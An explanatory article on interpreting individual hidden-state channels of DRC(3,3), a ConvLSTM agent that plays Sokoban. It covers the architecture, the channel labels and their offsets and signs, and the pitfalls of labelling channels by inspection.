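# Interpreting individual channels and units in convolutional recurrent networks

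## Channels and units in a convolutional recurrent network

A convolutional recurrent network is a neural network that processes grid-shaped input, such as an image or a game board, and keeps a memory of the same shape. The memory is a stack of grids of numbers. Each grid is a channel, and each number in a grid is a unit. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work inside, try to establish what a given channel or unit represents and how much to trust the answer.

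The best-documented case is DRC(3,3), a network with 1.29 million parameters that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind designed the architecture in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained and released their own copy in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), and most of the channel-by-channel work is on that copy.

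### Convolution, recurrence and the ConvLSTM

A convolution computes each square of an output grid from a small neighbourhood of the input. With a 3×3 kernel, the output at a square is a weighted sum of the nine input values at and around that square, plus a constant, the bias. The kernel is the set of nine weights, and it stays the same at every square. Where the input has several channels, each pairing of an input channel with an output channel has its own kernel. Output channel k at column x and row y is then

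out_k(x, y) = b_k + Σ W_km(u, v) · in_m(x + u, y + v)

where the sum runs over all input channels m and over u and v from −1 to 1. Going from 32 channels to 32 channels takes 32 × 32 × 9 = 9,216 kernel weights, whatever the size of the board. Away from the edges, a local pattern that raises a channel's value in one part of the board raises it equally in any other part. Information also travels slowly: it can cross only one square per convolution.

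A recurrent network has memory because it computes its new state from the current input and its previous state, using the same weights at every step. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, splits this state into a cell state c, which is the internal memory, and a hidden state h, which the layer passes on. At each step, the layer computes gates that control what enters the cell state, what remains there and what comes out. In an ordinary LSTM, the state is a flat list of numbers, and full weight matrices connect every entry to every other. The ConvLSTM, which Shi and colleagues proposed in 2015 for short-range rainfall forecasting, replaces those matrices with convolutions, and its cell state, hidden state and gates are all stacks of grids.

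Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, write out the update for DRC(3,3). Let e be the encoded picture of the board, h_below the hidden state of the layer underneath, and h_previous and c_previous the layer's own states from the last pass. One pass through a layer is then:

- i = tanh(W_i1 ∗ e + W_i2 ∗ h_below + W_i3 ∗ h_previous + b_i)
- j = sigmoid(the same form, with its own weights)
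- f = sigmoid(the same form, with its own weights)
- c = f · c_previous + i · j
- o = tanh(the same form, with its own weights)
- h = o · tanh(c)

The star stands for convolution and the dot for multiplication unit by unit. The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and the sigmoid squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. So i holds a candidate value, positive or negative, and j sets how much of it enters the cell state. The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell state survives, and o turns the cell state into output. (Textbooks usually give the letter i to the sigmoid gate, which is j here.)

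Suppose one channel has c_previous = 0.2, f = 0.5, i = 0.8 and j = 0.9 at some square. The new cell state is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82, and tanh(0.82) is about 0.68. The hidden state is then about 0.61 if o is 0.9 and about −0.61 if o is −0.9. Most LSTMs use a sigmoid for o, which can only shrink the output, but this network uses tanh, which can also reverse its sign. A strongly negative value in a hidden-state channel may therefore carry as much information as a strongly positive one.

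Squares influence one another only through the convolutions, since every other operation in the list acts on each unit separately.

### Sokoban and the Boxoban levels

In Sokoban, an agent moves up, down, left or right through a walled grid and must push every box onto a target. It cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible to finish. Culberson proved in 1997 that the game is PSPACE-complete, so no efficient general method for solving it is known. Researchers use the game as a benchmark for planning because short-sighted play often fails.

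The levels come from Boxoban, a collection that Guez and colleagues generated by program and released. Each level is a 10×10 grid with four boxes and four targets, and its outermost squares are always walls, leaving 8×8 squares for play. The collection has three grades of difficulty. The unfiltered levels are the generator's raw output. For the medium levels, Guez and colleagues trained a one-layer network whose memory they wiped at every time step, and kept only newly generated levels that it failed to solve in ten attempts. For the hard levels, they trained a DRC(3,3) to a success rate of about 85% on a mixture of the easier grades, then took 3,332 medium-type levels that it failed ten times. The medium and hard grades therefore reflect difficulty for particular networks, and the medium set is weighted towards levels that an agent without memory fails to solve.

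In the replication by Taufeeque and colleagues, the agent loses 0.1 points per move, gains 1 for each box it puts on a target, loses 1 for each box it takes off, and gains 10 for finishing the level. The median solution to a training level is 30 moves long and earns 11 points in total. The network receives the board as an image with one coloured pixel per square.

### The DRC(3,3) agent

DRC stands for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM ("Repeating" in the later papers). In DRC(3,3), the first 3 is the number of layers and the second is the number of ticks the network runs before each move. A tick is one pass through all the layers.

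When a new image arrives, two convolutions with 4×4 kernels encode it into 32 channels. This encoding goes to all three layers. Within a tick, the layers run in order, each taking in the hidden state of the layer below and its own state from the previous tick. The bottom layer has no layer below it, so it takes the top layer's hidden state from the previous tick. The second and third ticks repeat this with the same image and weights. The network therefore performs nine ConvLSTM updates in sequence for each move, and the state at the end of one move carries over to the next.

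Two additions to the plain ConvLSTM matter for interpreting its channels. The first, pool-and-inject, compensates for how slowly 3×3 kernels spread information across the board. The network takes each channel's average and maximum over the whole board, mixes these values linearly across channels, and feeds the results back as grids with the same value at every square. Information from one corner can therefore reach the opposite corner without passing through the squares between them. The second is an extra input grid, with ones along its border and zeros inside, that marks the board's edge.

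After the third tick, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network of fully connected layers, takes the top layer's hidden state as input, flattened into a list of 10 × 10 × 32 = 3,200 numbers. It passes them through 256 intermediate units and outputs a probability for each of the four moves and an estimate of future reward. The MLP has about 0.8 million of the network's 1.29 million parameters, more than the recurrent layers, which hold the memory.

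At each tick, every layer has six stacks of 32 channels: the hidden state h, the cell state c, and the four gates i, j, f and o. "The 96 channels" refers only to the hidden state, which has 32 channels in each of three layers. Each of those channels has 100 units, one per square, so the hidden state has 9,600 units. In the literature, "neuron" can mean either a channel or a unit. Taufeeque and colleagues in 2025 count layers from 0 and write L1H17 for channel 17 of the hidden state in layer 1, and L1O17 for the matching channel of the output gate. In the 2024 paper, layers are counted from 1 and C stands for channel, so its L3C29 is L2H29 in the newer notation.

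Taufeeque and colleagues trained the network with IMPALA, a model-free reinforcement learning method that makes moves more likely when they lead to more reward than the network predicted. They did not give the network a simulator of the game or a search procedure, and no part of the training target described plans, routes or box positions. So whatever the channels represent, they came to represent it because that helped the network earn reward. The network played 2.003 billion moves, running 256 games in parallel on 900,000 unfiltered levels.

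### Why this network became the test case

The network is easier to interpret partly because it is small. One person can look through all 96 channels, which nobody can do with the activations of a large language model. The game also helps, because the positions of walls, boxes and targets are visible, and a recording of the finished episode shows the route each box took. A researcher who suspects that a channel represents a box's future path can compare the channel with the route the box later took.

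DRC networks are interesting mainly because they behave in a way that suggests planning. Guez and colleagues forced trained networks to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, which gave them more computation on the same picture but no new information. Across five DRC networks and 5,000 medium levels, the share of levels solved rose by about 5%. A simpler LSTM with a flat state showed no such gain.

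The replication found the same effect. Taufeeque and colleagues define a thinking step as a time step in which the network receives the same observation again and its chosen move does not take effect. Six thinking steps at the start raised the solve rate on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points, and performance dipped slightly beyond 16 steps. This gain is net, since the agent newly solved 6.87% of levels but no longer solved 2.23%. On the newly solved levels, the agent without the extra steps had pushed its first box onto a target about four moves too early. In one such level, it then blocked one box while placing another, whereas with the extra steps it placed the boxes in a workable order.

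The solve rates in Taufeeque and colleagues' 2025 paper allow a comparison between this effect and that of architecture. Each cell shows the percentage of held-out levels solved, first without thinking steps and then with six.

| Network | Parameters | Unfiltered | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | 1.29 million | 99.3 → 99.7 | 76.6 → 81.3 | 42.8 → 49.7 |
| DRC(1,1) | 0.99 million | 89.4 → 92.6 | 28.1 → 33.9 | 7.8 → 9.8 |
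| ResNet (no memory) | 3.07 million | 97.9 | 59.4 | 26.2 |

The ResNet, a deep convolutional network without recurrence, has more than twice the parameters of DRC(3,3) but solves fewer levels. It keeps no state between steps, so extra thinking steps cannot help it. DRC(1,1) also gains from thinking steps, so the effect does not depend on having three layers or three ticks.

The agent also sometimes delays on its own by walking in a small loop near the start of a level without touching a box, although it loses points for every move. Forcing it to take six thinking steps removed about 75% of these early loops, and Taufeeque and colleagues conclude in the 2024 paper that the agent makes most of them to gain computing time.

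This kind of behaviour does not show what the network computes while it waits. Guez and colleagues deliberately treated planning as a property of an agent's behaviour and left the mechanism open. A network could in principle do better with extra ticks by running a set of good rules of thumb to completion, without ever representing a route. Finding out whether it represents one requires examining its memory.

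### Why one channel can be read as a map

Every layer of DRC(3,3) keeps the dimensions of the board, so for a 10×10 level, each hidden-state channel is also a 10×10 grid. The same kernels compute the channel at every square, so all its units apply the same function to their surroundings. If high values in a channel mean "a box will move right from here", they mean this at every square, and the whole channel can be overlaid on the board to show all the planned pushes to the right.

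The state of a flat LSTM can't be read this way. Each entry has its own weights and no location, so describing it would require specifying both what it represents and where. The grid shape also seems to improve performance. In the comparison by Guez and colleagues, replacing the ConvLSTM layers with flat LSTMs cut the share of unfiltered levels solved from 99% to 74% after a billion steps.

Matching dimensions allow each position in the cell state to represent the corresponding square, but a network could still spread the information about one square over many positions. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) argue in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* that Sokoban discourages this, because what happens to a square depends on its immediate neighbours. They tested this on their own DRC agent by trying to predict future moves at a square from the cell state at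 that square alone, and then from the 3×3 patch around it. Using the patch improved the predictions very little, so most of the relevant information was at the square itself.

Further support comes from tests on boards larger than those used in training. The MLP accepts only 10×10 boards, but the recurrent layers can run on a grid of any size. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the MLP with a simple readout that applies the same weights at every square and then pools the results. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that exceeded ten squares in both dimensions, including some with more than four boxes. That success rate is low, and the levels are often hard for people too, but a network whose memory was tied to particular squares of the training board would have been unlikely to solve that many.

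Many channels show a feature one or two squares away from its actual position on the board, so comparing a channel with the board requires correcting for this offset. Training does not penalise the offset because the next kernel can undo it. The border grid lets a channel behave differently near the walls. Pool-and-inject can give a channel the same value at every square, and such a channel describes the whole board or the upcoming move rather than individual squares.

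### From behaviour to single channels

A label is a proposed description of what a channel represents, such as "a box will move down from this square". Labels work best for monosemantic channels, which respond to one interpretable thing. A polysemantic channel responds to several unrelated things, so any short label for it will be wrong part of the time.

Researchers usually start with linear probes before studying single channels. A linear probe is a simple model trained to predict some property from a weighted sum of many channels. For each possible answer k, it computes a score w_k · g, where g is the vector of activations and w_k is a vector of learned weights, and it picks the answer with the highest score. Bush and colleagues used probes that read the 32 cell-state values at one square to predict whether a box would next leave that square upwards, downwards, to the left, to the right,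 or never. Such a probe has only 160 parameters, 32 for each of the five answers, so it can do little computation of its own. Reading a single channel is equivalent to using a probe that gives every other channel a weight of zero.

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not require the researcher to think of a property in advance. It is a second network that learns to reconstruct the activations as a combination of a few active features from a much larger set. Researchers hope that each feature will be monosemantic even where the original channels are not. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained SAEs on the 32 hidden-state values at each square and found that the interpretable features were already present in individual channels.

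Probes and autoencoders can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and observe the result. Ablation removes a component's information, for instance by setting its activations to zero or to their average, and measures how much performance falls. A large fall means the network relied on the component, whatever it represents. A causal intervention is a more specific test, in which the researcher sets an activation to a chosen value and checks whether behaviour changes as the component's label predicts. If a channel is supposed to mean "push right from here", raising it at a box's square should make the agent push the box to the right.

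Sokoban researchers moved through these methods over six years. Guez and colleagues had only behavioural evidence. Taufeeque and colleagues in 2024 and Bush and colleagues in 2025, working at the same time, used linear probes to extract the planned routes of boxes and intervened on them to change what the agent did. The two groups studied different networks, so channel numbers do not correspond between them. Bush and colleagues trained theirs for 250 million steps on 8×8 boards in a symbolic encoding. Adrià Garriga-Alonso of the research organisation FAR.AI is an author of both papers.

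In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues returned to the network released in 2024 and studied it mostly without probes. They inspected all 96 hidden-state channels by hand and labeled 75. They describe many of the labeled channels as direct records of where a box or the agent will go next.

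## Labelling channels by looking at their activations

The simplest way to label a channel is to watch its activations while the network plays and describe what they seem to track. Taufeeque and colleagues chose their 75 labels for DRC(3,3) this way, then checked them with scores and interventions.

### The procedure

A researcher runs the network on several levels and saves the hidden state after every tick. Each channel's saved values are drawn as a series of heat maps, with colour showing the value at each square. The researcher compares each heat map with the board at that moment and with the moves that followed, looking for something that coincides with the active squares. This may be an object already on the board, such as a target, or a move still to come. The comparison has to allow for the channel's offset.

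The next step is to write a label specific enough to test, such as "high at a square if a box will move right from it", and to look for counterexamples on other levels. A counterexample is any square where the channel is high but no box later moves right from it, or where a box does move right but the channel was low beforehand.

Some counterexamples to a label appear only in particular situations. When the agent pushes a box to the right, the agent also moves right, from the square just behind the box. If we look only at pushes, a channel for the box's moves looks the same as a channel for the agent's moves with an offset of one square. The two differ when the agent walks right without a box. Taufeeque and colleagues distinguish pushes from other moves in their channel notes, describing L1H21 as covering the agent's moves to the right, including pushes, and L1H28 as covering some of the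 agent's moves without a box.

With 96 channels and three ticks, each move produces 288 heat maps, and a 30-move solution produces 8,640. Nobody can look at them all, so the inspector has to choose which levels, moves and ticks to look at. Taufeeque and colleagues do not report how many levels they looked at, how many people took part, or how regular a pattern had to be before they labelled a channel.

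### One clear channel

L1H13 is labelled "box moves right". Suppose a box stands in an open row, three squares to the left of a target. It needs three pushes, so the channel should be high at the box's square and at the two floor squares between the box and the target. The channel should be low at the target, where the box stops. After each push, its activation should drop at the square the box just left. L1H17, a channel for downward pushes, should stay low throughout.

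Taufeeque and colleagues show the "down" and "right" channels on a slightly harder level, where the target lies below and to the right of the box. Pushing the box down and then right is as good as pushing it right and then down. Both routes are visible in the sum of the two channels by the second tick of the first move, and the channels are about equally active at the box's square. Over the next few ticks, the routes grow from both ends, the "down" channel becomes more active than the "right" channel at the box's square, and the plan to push the box down first remains.

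Strictly speaking, the early heat maps contradict the label, since L1H13 is active at a square from which no push to the right follows. The label fits only if it means a candidate push, which becomes a prediction once the network's plan has settled. Someone who looked only at later ticks would miss this difference.

In their notes, Taufeeque and colleagues give L1H13 a value of about +0.75 for the box's moves to the right and only +0.02 for the agent's future positions, so the channel is close to monosemantic. It is unclear how its pattern is offset from the true position, because the note puts it one square to the left and the paper's table of computed offsets puts it one square up.

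### The seven groups

Taufeeque and colleagues sorted the 96 channels into seven groups.

| Group | What the channel marks | Channels | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Squares from which a box will move in one direction | 20 | L1H13 (right) |
| Agent movement | Squares from which the agent will move in one direction | 10 | L1H18 (down) |
| Grid next action (GNA) | The agent's coming move, at the agent's square | 4 | L2H26 (right) |
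| Pooled next action (PNA) | The agent's coming move, across the whole grid | 4 | L2H8 (down) |
| Entity | Mostly targets, in some cases also boxes or the agent | 8 | L1H22 (targets) |
| Combined path | Moves in two or more directions | 29 | L2H0 (all box moves) |
| No label | No pattern that the inspectors could make out | 21 | L0H3 |

Three of the box-movement channels represent up, six down, five left and six right. Of the agent-movement channels, three represent up, two down, one left and four right. Taufeeque and colleagues label seven of the box channels and one agent channel as long-term, meaning that they represent moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead, while the short-term channels cover roughly the next ten steps. They use the term "path channels" for the 59 channels in the box-movement, agent-movement and combined-path groups.

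The share of channels that counts as interpretable depends on the standard. Of the 96 channels, 75 (78%) have a label. Excluding the combined-path channels leaves 46 (48%). Only 38 (40%), including the next-action channels, stand for a single direction of movement.

The caution is warranted for the combined-path group because its labels usually predict less. A high L1H13 activation at a square suggests a push to the right, while a response in L2H0 suggests only that a box will leave the square, without indicating the direction. The group's channels also vary in how clear they are. L1H4 is arguably as clear as many single-direction channels, because it is positive for a box's moves to the left and negative for its moves to the right. Others in the group cannot be described briefly.

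### The notes behind the labels

The appendix contains informal notes on 76 of the channels, which give a better sense of the labels than the table does. Ten of the notes contain a question mark, and five contain the word "unclear". The notes on L0H28 and L1H19, two channels for downward pushes, include the remark "follower?", which presumably means that they copy other channels with a delay. Five channels (L0H19, L0H31, L2H12, L2H16 and L2H30) are assigned to a group but have no note.

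Many of the notes describe a channel as responding to several things. L1H25 is positive at boxes, slightly positive at walls and at squares outside the plan, negative along possible paths to targets, and very slightly negative where the agent will soon be. L0H14 is grouped as a long-term channel for downward pushes, which is accurate most of the time, but it sometimes also responds to the agent's moves to the right.

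Taufeeque and colleagues call L2H25 unclear, except that its activation at one square, (8, 9), is a constant negative number for the first half of an episode and then rises steadily. If the coordinates start from 0, as the channel numbers do, this square lies in the outer wall, where no box or agent can be. The researchers suggest, with a question mark, that the channel tracks either value (the network's estimate of future reward) or the number of steps so far. These two readings are hard to separate in ordinary episodes, because progress and elapsed time increase together. Forced thinking steps might help, since time then passes while the board stays the same. Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless list L2H25 under combined paths, although their note on it mentions no path.

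The grouping is inconsistent elsewhere too. The notes on L1H2, L1H11 and L1H23 all describe a box's moves to the left, but L1H11 is in the box-movement group and the other two are in the combined group. L2H17 is also in the combined group, although it responds much more strongly to targets than to the future positions of boxes. L2H19 has no label, but its note describes future moves of the agent in three directions, marked as unclear, which seems to fit the combined group at least as well as L2H25 does. These cases would shift the counts by only a few channels, but they mean that the group sizes are approximate.

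### What looking can find

A researcher who starts from a fixed list of properties can find only those properties. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes for seven properties: the direction in which the agent leaves each square, the direction in which a box leaves each square, the next box, the next target, the next action, whether the agent is pacing in a loop, and value. The two direction probes cover every square, but only for the next time the agent or a box leaves it.

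The probe's labels omit some information that the long-term channels contain. Suppose one box will pass through a square going right, and a second box will later pass through it going down. The probe's correct answer for that square is "right", which omits the later push. When Taufeeque and colleagues followed such squares over time in 2025, the long-term channel for the second push was active well before the first push. The matching short-term channel became active only after the first push. The long-term channel's activity also fell after the first push, in every direction except up.

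Other notes describe properties that few people would have thought to list, and each is specific enough to test later. L1H15 marks pushes to the right that end on a target. L2H2 is high when the agent stands below a box that is already on a target, or in similar positions. In L1H9, values in the surrounding wall increase from step to step, as a timer's would.

### Labels fitted after the fact

Inspection is easy to get wrong because an inspector can choose the label, the offset, the sign and the time horizon after seeing the heat maps, and with 96 channels some combinations will match by chance. Taufeeque and colleagues also qualify some of their labels. They describe L0H16 as marking pushes to the right, but "not all" of them, and L2H6 as marking the next target, but "not always". Hardly any heat map could contradict such a label unless the label also specifies which cases it leaves out.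 A sound check would be to fix the wording first and then test it on levels that weren't used to write it.

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known demonstration of how convincing a false label can be. BERT is a language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, and the paper treats each number as a neuron. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that gave neuron 221 its highest values asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with dates, and among sentences from novels, they described people handling objects. Each collection suggested a clear label, but the three labels had nothing in common.

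Bolukbasi and colleagues then measured how often this kind of pattern appears. Two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it came from a neuron, a random direction (a random weighted sum of all the neurons) or a random draw of sentences. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, 82% of those from random directions and 14% of the random draws. A neuron had on average 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together in BERT's representation, so the top ten sentences for almost any direction tend to resemble one another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that Bolukbasi and colleagues give no confidence intervals. With only 25 neurons, the true rate for neurons could plausibly be between about 60% and 90%, which is still far above the rate for random draws.

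Sokoban offers some protection against this illusion because whether a box leaves a square to the right is a fact that can be checked, while whether ten sentences share a theme is a matter of judgement. A heat map also shows both the active and inactive squares. A random-direction control would still be worth running, and Taufeeque and colleagues do not report one for their inspection. So many channels contain parts of routes that a random mixture of them would probably trace routes too, and an inspector might well label it a combined-path channel. The 29 combined-path labels are therefore weaker evidence than the 20 box-movement labels that individual channels are meaningful.

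*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a related control, which is to apply each interpretability method to a network with random weights as well, since many methods return plausible explanations even there. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparent responses to photographs of people, because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. For DRC(3,3), the control would mean inspecting an untrained copy. Random kernels still pass on traces of the picture, so the copy might also appear to have "entity" channels. It would be much harder to explain channels that mark a push twenty moves ahead as an effect of random kernels.

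### Testing labels on people

Some researchers have measured how well people understand a channel by asking them to predict which images activate it more. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested 767 units from nine image classifiers. In the convolutional networks, each unit was a whole channel. Participants saw nine images that activated the channel strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then picked which of two further images activated it more. When the two images came from the extremes of the channel's activation range, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

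Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the models with less extreme images. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile of activation, and channels that were easy to interpret from the most extreme images were not reliably easy to interpret from these. Learning what the strongest activations looked like told participants much less about the rest of a channel's behaviour.

Later work traces part of the problem to how researchers rate labels. They usually show people the most strongly activating inputs and ask whether the label fits. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that this measures only recall, the share of the active inputs that the label covers. In Sokoban, the label "floor" would cover every square from which a box can be pushed, so it would have perfect recall for L1H13 while predicting almost nothing about where the channel activates. *Circuit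 Insights* (2025) adds that when a feature has several kinds of content, its description reflects whichever kind dominates the top examples. The paper instead samples inputs from the whole range of activation. Someone who looked only at the squares where L0H14 activates most strongly could easily miss the agent's moves to the right.

Rating labels on all inputs is expensive, and human error matters more there. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that online workers misjudged whether a concept was present about 13% of the time, even for concepts as clear as "lizard". If 100 of 10,000 images contained a lizard, a worker with that error rate would correctly mark about 87 of them but also wrongly mark about 1,290 of the others. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combine several ratings per image and choose carefully which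 images to show. Sokoban avoids most of this difficulty because a program can read the correct answer for every square from the recorded game.

Readers can't tell from the recorded game whether a second person would have written the same labels. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that some annotators saw nearly three times as many patterns per direction as others. Taufeeque and colleagues don't report having a second person label the channels without seeing the first set of labels. Their closest substitute is a program they wrote to label channels automatically, which reproduced all four PNA labels, three of the four GNA labels, and many but not all of the box and agent labels.

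A second person could inspect all 96 channels with little effort. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists Cohen's kappa as a measure of agreement between people who interpret the same component. Kappa is (a − e) / (1 − e), where a is the share of cases on which they agree and e is the share expected by chance. Two inspectors who assigned the seven groups at random, in the proportions that Taufeeque and colleagues found, would agree on about 20% of channels. Given that chance rate, agreement on 80% of channels would give a kappa of about 0.75. The review also describes a test of usefulness, which compares how well people predict a model's behaviour with and without an explanation. To test a channel's label this way, one would give someone the label and a new board and ask which squares will be active.

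## Why raw recurrent activations are hard to read

A raw heat map from DRC(3,3) often doesn't line up with the board. The active squares may be in the wrong place, a planned move may appear as a negative value, and a pattern that is clear at one tick may disappear at the next.

These problems have different causes. Convolution allows a channel's activity to appear a square or two away from what it represents. It also limits how far information travels in one pass, which is one reason the network has several channels for the same direction. Recurrence allows a channel's content to change from tick to tick, near and distant moves to be stored separately, and values to drift over an episode. Because an LSTM has gates, the researcher has six sets of numbers to choose from. Arbitrary signs and duplicated information can occur in any neural network, but the ConvLSTM makes both harder to deal with.

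### Displaced activity

Taufeeque et al. (2025) computed a (row, column) offset for each of the 96 hidden-state channels, with negative numbers for up and left. Only 25 channels have an offset of (0, 0). Another 69 are shifted one square up, one square left, or both. L0H0 is shifted one square down, and L1H5 has the largest offset, at (−2, −1).

L1H5 represents upward moves that the agent makes without pushing a box. If the agent is going to move up from row 6, column 4, the channel is active at row 4, column 3. The offset is the same across the board, so shifting the whole heat map two rows down and one column right corrects it. Even with this offset, the activity stays on the grid, because the outer wall makes row 2 (counting from 0) the highest row from which the agent can move up, and moves from that row appear in row 0.

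Taufeeque and colleagues find the offsets by linear regression. Let h(r, q) be a channel's activation at row r and column q, and let F_m be a grid that shows where feature m is present. The regression fits

h(r, q) ≈ a + Σ b_m · F_m(r − dr, q − dq)

where the sum runs over 17 features. Five describe the current board: the agent, floor, boxes on targets, boxes off targets and empty targets. The other 12 describe the future, with three for each direction: whether a box will leave the square that way, whether the agent will, and whether the agent's very next move is in that direction. The last of these has the same value at every square. Taufeeque and colleagues fit the regression 25 times for each channel, once for every combination of dr and dq from −2 to 2, and keep the combination with the smallest error.

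They then looked at all 96 channels and judged every computed offset to be correct. But about a quarter of their 48 informal notes that state an offset give a different one from the table. For example, L1H14's offset is one square up in the notes and one square left in the table.

The regression also assumes that everything in a channel has the same offset, and it can't detect shifts of more than two squares. L1H5 is already at that limit. In the PNA channels, the main pattern covers the whole grid and looks the same at any shift, so the computed offset can reflect only the channel's other contents.

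For some channels, the offset depends on how we word the label. L1H29 represents squares from which the agent will move up, with an offset of one square up. We could equally say it has no offset and represents squares that the agent will enter by moving up. Both descriptions predict the same heat maps, so we can't use the maps to choose between them. The note on L2H5 uses the second wording, describing the "incoming" squares of the agent's moves to the right.

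Of the 71 displaced channels, 70 have offsets that point up, left or both, and none has an offset that points right. If the offsets were arbitrary, we would expect them to point in all directions, because a 3×3 kernel can shift a pattern equally easily in any direction. The bias probably comes from the encoder, which uses 4×4 kernels. A kernel with an even width has no central square, so its reference point has to be a square next to the centre.

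Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) show in *Convolution with even-sized kernels and symmetric padding* that TensorFlow's padding convention for even-sized kernels shifts the output by an average of half a square up and left at each layer. After n layers, the output has shifted n/2 squares up and n/2 squares left. In image classifiers they trained with 2×2 kernels, the activity visibly crowded towards the top-left corner.

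If the DRC(3,3) encoder follows the same convention, its two layers shift the picture one square up and one left, which matches the offset of 21 channels. The average offset over all 96 channels is only about half a square in each direction, which would mean that the trained kernels undo part of the shift. Taufeeque and colleagues do not discuss the cause, so this explanation is an inference. Training a copy with the convention reversed would be an easy test, because most of the offsets should then point down and right.

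Papers may also define offsets differently, so comparing offsets between papers requires checking each definition. For the target channel L2H17, Taufeeque and colleagues gave an offset of (1, 0) in 2024 and (−1, 0) in 2025, presumably because the 2024 value is the correction and the 2025 value is the displacement.

### Moves with negative values

L1H13 is positive where a box will move right, but L1H17 is negative where a box will move down. Three of the six channels for downward pushes (L0H14, L1H17 and L1H19) use negative values. A heat map that shows only positive values would omit these pushes. Adding L1H13 to L1H17 without flipping the sign of one would make two planned routes cancel where they meet.

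The sign of a channel is arbitrary even in an ordinary LSTM. If we flip the sign of every weight and bias that produces the candidate value i in one channel, the channel's cell state and hidden state also change sign. If we then flip every weight that takes this channel as input, the network behaves exactly as before, so nothing in training favors one sign over the other.

Maximum pooling is an exception, because changing all the signs in a grid makes its largest value the smallest. DRC(3,3) uses maximum pooling to spread the next move from the GNA channels to the PNA channels. This may be why no GNA channel's representation of its move has a minus sign in the notes.

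The tanh output gate of DRC(3,3) can be negative, so the cell state and hidden state can represent the same move with opposite signs. For example, if a square has i = −0.8, j = 0.9 and o = −0.7, and no memory carried over from the previous tick, its cell state is −0.8 × 0.9 = −0.72. Since tanh(−0.72) is about −0.62, the hidden state is −0.7 × −0.62, or about +0.43.

The note on L0H2, another channel for downward pushes, matches this pattern, with a positive hidden state and negative i, c and o. But the signs in the notes can't all be literal. Some notes give a minus sign for j, which is always between 0 and 1. The notes on L1H17 and L0H24 give minus signs for h, c and o, but h is o multiplied by tanh(c), so it would be positive if both o and c were negative. The inspectors probably used a minus sign to mean that the value was lower than at the surrounding squares.

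A negative value can also represent a feature of its own rather than the absence of the positive one. L2H7 is positive at boxes and targets that still need solving and negative at targets that already hold a box. L0H10 is negative where the agent will walk down without a box and positive where it will walk up. Examining the two ends of the range separately and including the sign in the label solves this problem. A regression does part of this automatically, since a feature that lowers the activation gets a negative coefficient.

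An activation near zero is also ambiguous, because the cell state may be near zero or the output gate may be suppressing a nonzero cell state.

### Content that changes between ticks

After the first tick on a new image, L2H27 is negative at the agent's square and positive at squares above and to the left of it. By the third tick, L2H27 is the PNA channel for "left", and its values are high across the whole grid if the agent is about to move left. A researcher who looked only at the first tick would call it an agent-position channel.

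Taufeeque and colleagues describe how both kinds of content help produce the next move. At the first tick, the pattern around the agent in L2H27 helps the GNA channels' gates pick out the agent's square from the rest of the planned route. At the second tick, the GNA channel for the coming move becomes strongly active at that square. Max pooling then spreads this value over the grid, and at the third tick the corresponding PNA channel is high everywhere.

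The network can reuse L2H27 because the MLP reads the top layer only after the third tick. Until then, the channel's content affects only the recurrent layers. It is less clear how the network behaves differently at each tick. The image and the weights are the same at all three, so the difference must come from the state left by the previous tick, but Taufeeque and colleagues do not explain how.

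Each tick needs its own label, because averaging the three would produce a pattern that fits neither description of L2H27. L2H27 is the only channel whose notes single out the first tick, and Taufeeque and colleagues do not say whether they looked for similar changes in the others.

Neuroscientists studying short-term memory use the term "dynamic coding" for activity whose meaning changes over time. *From Thought to Action* (2025), a study of brain activity during language production, describes the standard test for it, in which researchers train a decoder on activity from one moment and test it on activity from another. The decoder works at both moments if the code is stable, but only around the time it was trained on if the code changes, even though the information is present throughout. The study found that the code for the letters people were producing changed over time. For DRC(3,3),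 the same test would need only nine scores per property, one for each pairing of a training tick with a test tick.

Artificial recurrent networks also show dynamic coding. *Recurrent neural network models for working memory of continuous variables* (2021) studied a network with 100 recurrent units that had to remember the orientations of two lines over two delays. Some units tuned to the first line's orientation during the first delay changed their tuning during the second. *Optimal information loading into working memory explains dynamic coding* lists several other trained networks with similar behaviour. In one, activity during the stimulus was almost uncorrelated with activity late in the delay.

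Even a unit with a consistent meaning may show it only briefly. *Ensemble perspective for understanding temporal credit assignment* (2021) followed units in recurrent networks as they classified handwritten digits. It measured each unit's selectivity on a scale from 0 (responds identically to every digit) to 1 (responds to only one digit). Most units responded to a mixture of digits, and their selectivity emerged only shortly before the network made its decision, so their earlier activations would have given little basis for labeling them.

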